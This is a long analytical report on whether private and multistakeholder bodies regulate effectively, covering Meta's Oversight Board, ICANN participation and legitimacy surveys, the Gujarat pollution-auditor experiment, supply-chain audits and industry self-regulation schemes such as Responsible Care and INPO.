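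By the end of 2021, users had sent Meta's Oversight Board more than 1.1 million appeals, and the board had published 20 decisions, about one for every 55,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 14 of the 20. Because the board looks for difficult cases, this rate doesn't measure how often Meta gets things wrong, but it does show that the board was willing to rule against the company that pays for it.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between a ruling and a recommendation. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Losing one video affected Hun Sen much less than losing an account that reached millions of people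 around the time of an election would have.

Like GNI's auditors, the board depends heavily on what the company tells it. When it reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked 46 questions and Meta declined to answer seven. Later that year, leaked documents showed that a programme called cross-check gave millions of prominent users special treatment, although Meta had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board publicly criticised the company for this and spent a year examining the programme.

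### Three-quarters of what?

Between 2020 and 2025, Meta's Oversight Board made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That figure probably overstates implementation, because the board's own statements in 2025 gave a similar one, 74%, for "implementation or progress", which includes work that Meta has started and may not finish. The board tracks implementation itself, and distinguishes between changes it can verify using published information and those for which it has only Meta's word.

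Meta also keeps count. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, puts the number of recommendations that the company had responded to by December 2025 at 326. The appendix to that report sorts 89 of them by their status in the second half of 2025:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
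| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

Meta called 24% of the recommendations in the appendix complete. This is consistent with the higher figure, because the appendix seems to leave out most of the recommendations Meta had finished or rejected earlier. But it shows that the success rate depends heavily on whether "in progress" counts as success. Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only 14% of the policy ones, though some of the policy ones were quite new.

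All of these figures also count a small wording change the same as a major reform. Some of the reforms were substantial. In February 2024 the board called Meta's rule on manipulated videos incoherent, partly because it covered videos only if they were made with AI and showed people saying things they hadn't said. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made content, and credited the board's criticism. Meta also agreed to adopt, in full or in part, 26 of the board's 32 recommendations on cross-check. It is hard to imagine Meta publishing that much about cross-check without the leak and the board's inquiry.

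### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations of its rules. It also relaxed its hateful speech policy, for example by allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. It did not first consult the Oversight Board, which it had created to advise on questions like these.

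The board was mild in its first public reaction, welcoming a new approach to fact-checking. It replied more fully on 23 April, in 11 decisions on posts about subjects such as gender identity and anti-immigrant riots in Britain. The board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing to show that it had first examined the risks to human rights. It told Meta to assess those risks and report on them every six months. It also ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported the British riots.

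Meta removed the three posts but kept its new policies. The board judges posts against Meta's own rules as well as its human rights commitments, so Meta can change the basis for future rulings by rewriting its rules. GNI was also poorly placed to object, because its principles cover government demands, not a company's own speech rules.

### Money that Meta can't take back

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more.

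In 2024 Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). It then reduced the board's funding in early 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028. In May 2026 it agreed to provide extra funding to keep the board running through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, but *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that it was $13 million, less than half the annual minimum Meta promised in 2024. Meta may still stop funding the board after 2028.

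There is no proof that Meta cut the funding to punish the board for its criticism, and the company may have wanted to save money. Even so, in 2027 the people deciding how hard to criticise Meta will know that their jobs depend on its next funding decision. The trust protects individual rulings well but gives the board little long-term security.

The board's remit has grown. At first users could appeal only when Meta removed a post, but since 2021 they have also been able to challenge posts that Meta leaves up. In January 2026 the board took its first case about a permanent account ban. Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has renewed its promises to refer difficult cases, consult the board on broad policy questions and answer its recommendations publicly. Meta had made much the same promises before January 2025.

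### One song and 286 police requests

In early 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review an Instagram clip of a drill rap track. The police said it could provoke violence, and Meta removed it. This was a government request to restrict speech, so it came within GNI's scope as well as the Oversight Board's.

The board took the case, ruled that Meta should not have removed the clip and published its reasons. Through a freedom of information request, it also learned that the police had asked platforms to review or remove drill music 286 times in a year, and that the platforms had removed it 255 times. It recommended that Meta set up a standard system for such requests and publish data about them. Meta had to obey the ruling on the clip, but it was free to refuse the recommendations, which affected far more people.

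A GNI auditor could have looked at how Meta handles police requests in general, interviewed the staff who made the decision and compared London with other cities. That would have been a better way to find a systematic problem. But Meta would have had a say in whether the audit included the case, and could have kept non-public details out of GNI's annual report. The musician might never have learned about the review, and GNI could not have ordered Meta to restore the clip.

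GNI's broader scope matters most for people who have nothing to appeal. The musician knew that his song had disappeared, but someone whose private messages a company hands to the police may never find out. The Oversight Board does not hear such cases. GNI's auditors can examine them if the law allows the company to disclose that the request exists.

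## Who gets a say in these bodies, and do those affected accept them?

In most multistakeholder bodies, campaign groups speak for the people the rules are meant to protect. GNI's board, for example, has no seat for the internet users whose messages governments demand. ICANN gives users slightly more say, because its committee for individual users chooses one director.

### Five boards out of forty

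MSI Integrity, a research group that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, published the broadest count of seats in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). The report covers 40 international bodies that set standards for companies or governments, including FSC and GNI but not ICANN. The group interviewed hundreds of people over ten years, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, and observed some of the bodies' meetings.

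Almost every board whose make-up was public included both industry and civil society, and 40% included governments. Only five (13%) had seats for affected people, such as farm workers or villagers living near a mine. Affected people did not hold a majority on any board.

MSI Integrity argues that campaign groups can be poor substitutes for affected people because the groups are often short of money, disagree with one another and need the companies' support to change anything important. Affected people also know things that a campaigner in a distant capital may not, such as whether workers on a plantation dare to talk to an inspector. MSI Integrity checked the monitoring rules of the ten oldest and ten newest bodies for anything that would make it safer to speak up, such as protection against reprisals or an independent interpreter. None of the 20 dealt with the full range of problems. Most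 bodies also did not require unannounced inspections.

Almost a third of the 40 had no complaints procedure of their own. The other 27 had one, but few made it easy to use:

| What the complaints procedure offered | Bodies, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Information online in a language other than English | 10 |
| Published outcomes of particular complaints | 7 |
| Formal help for people who complain | 6 |
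| A requirement to consult victims about the remedy | 3 |

MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". It still saw these bodies as useful places to learn and build trust, but said governments should not treat them as a substitute for law. It preferred programmes that workers design and can enforce through legally binding contracts.

The findings on seats and complaints are solid, and they are embarrassing for organisations that advertise their concern for these people. The review's conclusion that the bodies have failed goes further than the evidence. It rests partly on the finding that only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on affected people in the previous five years. Failing to measure this is a serious fault, but it does not show whether the bodies were doing any good. With affected people on only five boards, the review also could not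 test whether giving them seats leads to better protection. Other researchers have not filled the gap. Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019), a review of two decades of literature, found too few comparisons between bodies, too little survey data and too little work on who gains and who loses.

Bennett Freeman called the verdict premature in a reply that the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic published in a series it ran with MSI Integrity. Freeman is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded GNI, led the process that produced another of the 40 and sat on the boards of two more. He argues that the founders wanted to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and never expected to replace them. But he concedes that the founders of the four bodies he knew best involved too few people from poorer countries, and that the Fair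 Labor Association, which works on conditions in clothing factories, had no trade unions on its board. He also accepts that it is hard to show any direct effect on people's rights.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because both also want binding law. They disagree mainly about whether a weak body is worth having in the meantime. MSI Integrity worries that such a body gives the impression that someone has dealt with the abuse, which could delay a law. This is plausible, but neither side gives an example of a multistakeholder body stopping a law that was on its way.

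A few initiatives are harder to fit into the argument because they try to change governments instead of companies. *Assessing the Evidence*, by Brockmyer and Fox, covers five of them, including the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which companies and governments disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals. These schemes are meant to strengthen the state, whereas a timber label is meant to make up for a weak one. Local campaigners can use the disclosed figures against their own government, so a seat may be worth more to them than one in a labelling scheme, but it can also be more dangerous. Freeman says that governments have periodically harassed anti-corruption activists who worked in the initiative's national groups. MSI Integrity describes the evidence on what government transparency schemes achieve as sparse.

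### What it costs to take part

A body can be open to everyone and still hear mostly from people who can afford to attend. *Lessons from Internet Governance to AI Governance* (Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez, 2024) cites a UN expert's list of obstacles: visas, the cost of flights and hotels, poor access to information, and short comment deadlines. Short deadlines are hardest on groups that have to translate a draft before their members can discuss it.

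The number of processes is a further problem. Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez cite a count of 50 active international initiatives on AI governance in October 2023. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. In Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the researcher Nanjira Sambuli mentions around 600 sets of non-binding rules for technology. Kurbalija's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) puts the number of initiatives and proposals on AI and ethics at over 1,000.

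Even the smallest of these numbers is too many for a small organisation to follow. A hypothetical rights group with two policy staff, each able to follow three processes properly, could cover six of the 50. A company with 20 such staff could cover them all. Fixed voting shares like FSC's stop companies from outvoting everyone else by sheer numbers, but they don't give campaigners time to read the drafts.

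Sambuli adds that civil society seats usually go to large international NGOs with offices in capital cities. A company can pay for smaller groups to attend, but those groups then have a reason not to upset it. She warns that a meeting can look diverse while several participants argue for the same position.

ICANN has unusually good data on who takes part. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) draws on interviews with 467 board members, staff and other participants. Of these, 120 were white men over 40 from richer countries who spoke advanced English. Only five were women of colour aged 40 or under from poorer countries who spoke moderate English at best. Board members and staff were overrepresented among the interviewees, but the sample of other participants broadly matched ICANN's published attendance figures.

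ICANN has a large language services programme, yet participants saw English as the biggest source of unequal influence, just ahead of the divide between richer and poorer regions. Almost half gave language the highest possible inequality score. About 91% of interviewees from richer countries had advanced English, compared with 69% of those from poorer ones. Several said that people with weaker English hesitate to take the microphone, but one person with strong English said that "anybody can learn English anywhere".

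These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers could interview only people who had taken part, most of whom still did. One interviewee had stopped after experiencing sexual intimidation. The figures leave out people who gave up earlier or could never afford a first trip.

### Who trusts ICANN?

The same interviews, held between October 2018 and July 2019, are some of the best evidence of whether people accept a multistakeholder body. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) asked ICANN participants to rate their confidence in how ICANN currently works, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). They also asked 62 people who worked on internet policy but took no part in ICANN.

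| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| ICANN board | 30 | 3.00 |
| Other ICANN participants | 305 | 2.45 |
| Internet policy specialists outside ICANN | 62 | 2.18 |

Confidence in ICANN was lower among people further from its centre, though even the outside specialists were slightly above "moderate". Differences between interest groups were small. Academics averaged 2.79 and government representatives 2.58, although governments have no vote on the board. Registries and registrars averaged 2.45, which seems low if the industry has captured ICANN, and civil society averaged 2.39.

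Participants from poorer regions were, if anything, more confident than the rest. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 and Latin America 2.69, compared with 2.51 for North America and 2.42 for Europe, though these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Russia and Central Asia had the lowest average, 2.05, but it is based on very few people.

This could mean that ICANN's efforts to include poorer regions have worked. It has spent heavily since 2012 on bringing in people from underrepresented places. But it could also be a selection effect, because people with little confidence in ICANN have less reason to keep attending.

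A second survey somewhat supports the selection explanation. It covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society who did not work on internet policy. They came from six countries and from international organisations. On a scale from 0 to 3, leaders in the Philippines and South Africa gave ICANN 1.27 and 1.29, while those in the United States gave it 1.93. Brazil, at 1.86, doesn't fit the pattern. ICANN's overall average was 1.70, slightly above FSC's 1.6 and fifth among 14 global institutions. However, half of the leaders had no opinion of ICANN or skipped the question.

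People also seem to trust the organisations they attend. ICANN's participants rated it 2.54 overall and the Internet Governance Forum 2.02. The outside specialists, whom the researchers recruited from the forum's regulars, rated the forum 2.52 and ICANN 2.18. So Jongen and Scholte's finding that their interviewees trust private internet bodies more than governments partly reflects who goes to such meetings.

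The researchers did not survey the general public, because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN, so the results leave out nearly everyone who depends on a domain name. While the interviews were under way, ICANN's plan to lift the .org price caps drew thousands of objections. People can object to a decision and still accept the organisation that made it, so the objections don't contradict the moderate confidence that participants reported. But that confidence was clearly a poor guide to how customers would react to a decision that might cost them money. The interviews also ended before the attempted sale of .org, after which some participants might have given lower scores.

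### Can good results make up for narrow participation?

Defenders of narrow bodies often argue that people will accept rules from a group they did not choose if the rules work. In Scharpf's terms, this is legitimacy from output instead of input.

The ICANN interviews allow a partial test. Jongen and Scholte also asked participants to rate ICANN's accountability and its work keeping the internet technically stable, and to say how unequal they thought influence was. For the 348 people with complete answers, they estimated how each answer was related to overall confidence, holding the other answers constant.

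If someone has an even chance of being above a given level of confidence in ICANN, scoring it one point higher on technical stability raises that chance to about 64%, and scoring it one point higher on accountability raises it to about 78%. Perceiving one point more inequality between richer and poorer regions lowers it to about 39%. Perceived inequality of language, age, gender or race made no detectable difference, even among people disadvantaged by it, though the sample contained fairly few of them. When Jongen and Scholte asked people to explain their confidence in ICANN in their own words, only 20 of the 467 mentioned any of these inequalities.

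The claim is about half right. Confidence goes with good technical results, and most participants seem to tolerate unequal influence even though they call it a problem. But accountability was at least as closely related to confidence as results were, which suggests that a body with good results still has to explain its decisions. These numbers are limited evidence, because someone who likes ICANN will probably rate everything about it highly. A related article on the same survey, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, found that many features of ICANN's purpose, procedure and performance were linked to confidence but together did not fully explain it.

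Participants considered inclusion important. Asked how far ICANN should give all stakeholders the opportunity to take part in policymaking, they gave an average rating of 3.67 out of 4, not far below the 3.89 for technical stability.

The claim holds best when everyone wants the same result and can see whether they are getting it. The IETF, whose technical standards plainly work, had the highest score of any internet body in the survey, 3.14 among ICANN's participants and 2.80 among outsiders. A price cap is different because the registry and the charity that pays it want opposite results, so it matters a lot who took part in the decision. Many rules for frontier developers would be more like the price cap, since a delay that reassures the public costs the developer money.

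### The São Paulo guidelines and the UN review

The *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, produced at the NETmundial internet governance meeting in São Paulo in April 2024, try to define a fair process through 13 principles and 12 steps, which run from defining the issue to monitoring the outcome. Under the guidelines, organisers should give weaker participants the information, resources and skills they need, respect the languages people speak, and report how they used the comments they received. The guidelines are also meant to help identify processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name".

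The guidelines were well received. Kurbalija welcomed their attention to power, warning that talks between trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities can be superficial or even manipulative if nobody addresses the imbalance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also praised the meeting's final statement for tackling unequal power directly.

The guidelines are specific enough to identify some failures. ICANN's handling of the .org price caps fell short of the eighth step, on answering comments, and the tenth, which calls for giving the community a way to respond to outcomes that go against its interests. But they don't specify a minimum number of seats for affected people, who should pay for travel, or what should happen to an organiser who ignores the guidelines. According to Kurbalija, the meeting also called for less duplication between governance bodies. Less duplication might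 help a group with two policy staff more than any of the 12 steps would.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and acknowledged that many developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in digital policymaking. It called on the forum to involve more of these countries and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way to fund the forum. It also "took note" of the São Paulo guidelines, which does not commit anyone to following them.

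Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called the outcome "a significant victory". Rosas works for the Internet Society, which has long supported the multistakeholder approach. It was a victory for the forum, which can now plan for the long term, but the negotiations were difficult. Afnic, the registry for .fr, describes objections to several dozen paragraphs of one draft and then to a compromise version, until the Assembly's president intervened. Governments then adopted the text without a vote. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a summary of the closing debate, describes continuing tension between the multistakeholder model and state sovereignty, and gives 2035 as the date of the next review.

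Some of that tension comes from countries that multistakeholder bodies tend to leave out. Sambuli notes that many of these countries prefer negotiations between governments, partly because they already know how to take part in them. At the UN, a small country has a seat and a vote without needing an invitation. That doesn't necessarily give its citizens a say, though, and it does little to help people whose own government has shut down the internet.

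## What happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors?

Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect tend to report fewer problems. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a reform stopped industrial plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, added checks on the auditors' work, and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. FSC's forest certifiers and GNI's assessors still depend on their clients much as Gujarat's auditors did before the reform.

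### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollution. The scheme's written safeguards were respectable. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

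*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The economists and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, which had four parts:

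- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice the usual price.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

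Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Comparing the two sets of readings shows how far the auditors' reports were from the truth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges put there | 19% | 14% |
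| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. False readings tended to be just under the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement was not only due to better auditors signing up.

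About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

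The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. A voluntary scheme without comparable penalties might get honest reports but no drop in pollution. The reform also did not get more plants to file, as roughly 30% submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

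### Which part did the work?

Plants in the new system got random assignment of auditors, pooled fees, higher pay and re-measurement all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Only the bonuses started later. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began, so the bonuses can't explain the whole improvement. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing.

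Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. With random assignment but no minimum fee, they might not be able to afford the laboratory tests. This is plausible, but it means the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough by itself.

### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

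*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly at factories that global brands had selected. Its auditors looked for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory with one another and adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find fewer violations.

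| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Unannounced visit | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

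Auditors with more years in the job also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Having someone with a postgraduate degree on the team made no clear difference. Interviews with auditors suggested that teams of men and women did well partly because the mostly female workers talked more openly to women, while some male managers found it harder to talk openly to women.

The study covers far more places than the Gujarat experiment but is weaker evidence. The researchers did not randomise who paid. Nobody re-inspected the factories either, so a shorter list of violations could mean a more lenient auditor or a safer factory. But the 8% difference could easily understate the problem, because every audit came from the same company and a factory that switched to a more lenient one would not show up in the data. The count also treats a locked fire exit and an inadequate first-aid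 kit as one violation each.

### Certified three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed about 260 people. RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory on 20 August, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. The certificate was for SA8000, a private standard on working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of that standard, trapped some of the workers.

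A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026 (The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026)). The state of the building made the fire deadlier, whatever started it. Forensic Architecture's *Outsourcing Risk*, a reconstruction commissioned by a human rights group supporting the victims, blames factors including overcrowding and a fire exit with too little protection from smoke.

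RINA denies breaking any rules and says it can't release the audit report for legal reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the auditor missed the locked exits, ignored them or saw them temporarily unlocked.

Factories sometimes pay for their own SA8000 audits, but audits done for a buyer also failed at this factory. KiK, a German clothing retailer that bought from the factory, says in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that a third party audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained. The last audit was in December 2011. KiK wanted the clothes, so a bad report could have hurt it too.

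### How leniency pays

Auditors can become lenient without being bribed. Suppose two firms offer to inspect a factory that needs a certificate. One usually reports ten violations at similar factories, and the other reports four. The owner hires the second firm, which is probably also cheaper because it spends less time inspecting. The stricter firm must then become more lenient or lose business.

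The auditor also wants the owner to hire it again next year. Inspectors who make repeat visits can become friendlier with the managers, and they tend to look where they looked last time.

Audits can also miss problems because their scope is too narrow. In the supply-chain data, re-audits concentrated on the areas where earlier visits had found violations. If KiK's later audits did the same, they could have confirmed that the factory had fixed the known problems without finding a locked exit that the first auditor had missed.

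Most managers also know when the auditor is coming. In the supply-chain data, factories got several weeks' notice of announced visits, enough time to unlock a door or send child workers home. But auditors found only about 0.2 more violations on average when they came unannounced, so notice may matter less than one would expect.

Finally, the auditor's report usually stays confidential, as it does at GNI. Workers can't compare it with what they see every day, so a careless auditor may keep a good reputation until something goes badly wrong.

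### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Requires a pool of auditors who are all competent to inspect any client |
| Pooled fees | The client can't reward a good report or withhold payment for a bad one | Someone must collect the money and set a fee that covers the work |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to get close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn how the client works |
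| Back-checks | A false report becomes risky | Second inspections cost money, and the checkers might collude with auditors |
| Publication | Outsiders can spot errors | Reports may expose trade secrets or informants |
| Liability | Negligent auditors pay for the harm | Cases are slow, and auditors may avoid the riskiest clients |

The first, second and fourth remedies have the best evidence, but only when used together. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

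Rotation alone looks weak. In Gujarat, 29% of readings were false even with the three-year limit in place, because a lenient firm that lost a client to rotation could use its reputation to attract another. Rotating the individual inspectors within a firm may help a little, given the 4% difference in the supply-chain audits.

Neither study tested publication or liability. Liability would in principle give an auditor a reason to be careful even if the client paid, but victims may wait a very long time. Victims' groups in the Karachi case complained to the Italian government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA refused to sign the settlement that came out of mediation. The office could only recommend that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability (Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020)).

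Another case against RINA concerns a ferry it had certified, which sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. inforMARE reports that survivors and relatives sued in Genoa in 2013. Court-appointed experts found RINA's checks negligent, but they filed their report 18 years after the sinking, and the case was still pending when *Negligence by Rina* (Preve, 2026) described it.

India's national environmental audit rules of August 2025 provide for one of these remedies, random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another, it will also matter a lot who sets the fees and whether anyone re-measures the pollution.

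### The case for letting companies pay

Most private schemes can only get money for audits from the companies being audited. The Gujarat pool doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the plants did not pay into it. But the need for money justifies only making companies pay, not letting them choose the auditor, since a scheme could charge every member a fixed levy and assign the auditors itself.

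A better argument for giving companies some choice is that auditors need companies to give them access. Gujarat could threaten to close a plant that refused an audit, but a voluntary scheme can't. A company that distrusts its assigned auditor may withhold documents or leave the scheme, and a forest owner who leaves FSC can apply to PEFC instead.

The expertise an audit requires also matters. Any certified firm in Gujarat could take the standard pollution samples, so assigning auditors at random did little to lower quality. In more complex industries, an auditor may need months to understand a client, and the company may be better than the scheme's staff at judging which auditors are competent. The same may be true of evaluators of AI models (see below). Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for longer than a year.

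Defenders of client choice can also argue that reputation rewards strictness, since an honest company benefits from a strict auditor if buyers trust that auditor's certificates more. There is some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, but the premium wasn't enough to keep most of the market honest. Reputation should work better where there are only a few well-known auditors, though the US credit rating agencies were few and well known, and their ratings were still unreliable before the 2008 financial crisis.

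## When has private regulation had force in other industries?

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant after a bad audit. Private bodies vary widely in whether they impose comparable penalties. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with no outside checks and had expelled nobody after a decade, while the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can end a US broker's career. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety have leverage somewhere between these two.

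### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's US trade association responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

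The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how and by how much, so in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

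King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether an industry could regulate itself without formal penalties. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. After that, non-members sped up their annual emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up by only about 2. One possible reason is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to non-members.

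King and Lenox's data show fairly clearly that members did not improve faster than non-members, but not that joining made companies worse. When they compared each company only with its own record, the difference in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. However, in a later analysis that covered 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies' choice to join, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher than that of comparable plants.

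The programme may have done better on accidents. Over the same years, it prevented an estimated 3 or so accidents per 100 plants a year by one method, a cut of 69%, and 0.66 by another. These estimates are worryingly far apart, but both point to fewer accidents. Advice from other companies could plausibly help to prevent accidents but do little about routine emissions, because a company has its own reasons to avoid accidents, whereas its emissions mostly harm its neighbours.

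The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) attributes the overhaul partly to the growth of legal requirements, since laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, companies must renew their certificates every three years.

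Certification does not seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the published successor to that draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. This isn't very surprising, because auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing goals, and a company with an excellent system can still set modest goals.

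The industry's own numbers look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that members have cut the most serious class of process safety events by 24% since 2017. But the report doesn't compare members with non-members, who also improved in the 1990s.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The presidential commission investigating the accident recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones. The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any one plant could have turned the public against every utility.

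The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. Its report describes teams of about 20 people who inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for a single inspection. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them on site. The inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at how managers react to problems, and INPO discourages them from working through a checklist.

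INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets alone with the utilities' chief executives and shows them the grades for every site. In 2011 there were 26 chief executives. Around 10 to 15% of sites got a 3 or a 4, and the chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5, which INPO had last given in the late 1980s, meant the plant had to shut down.

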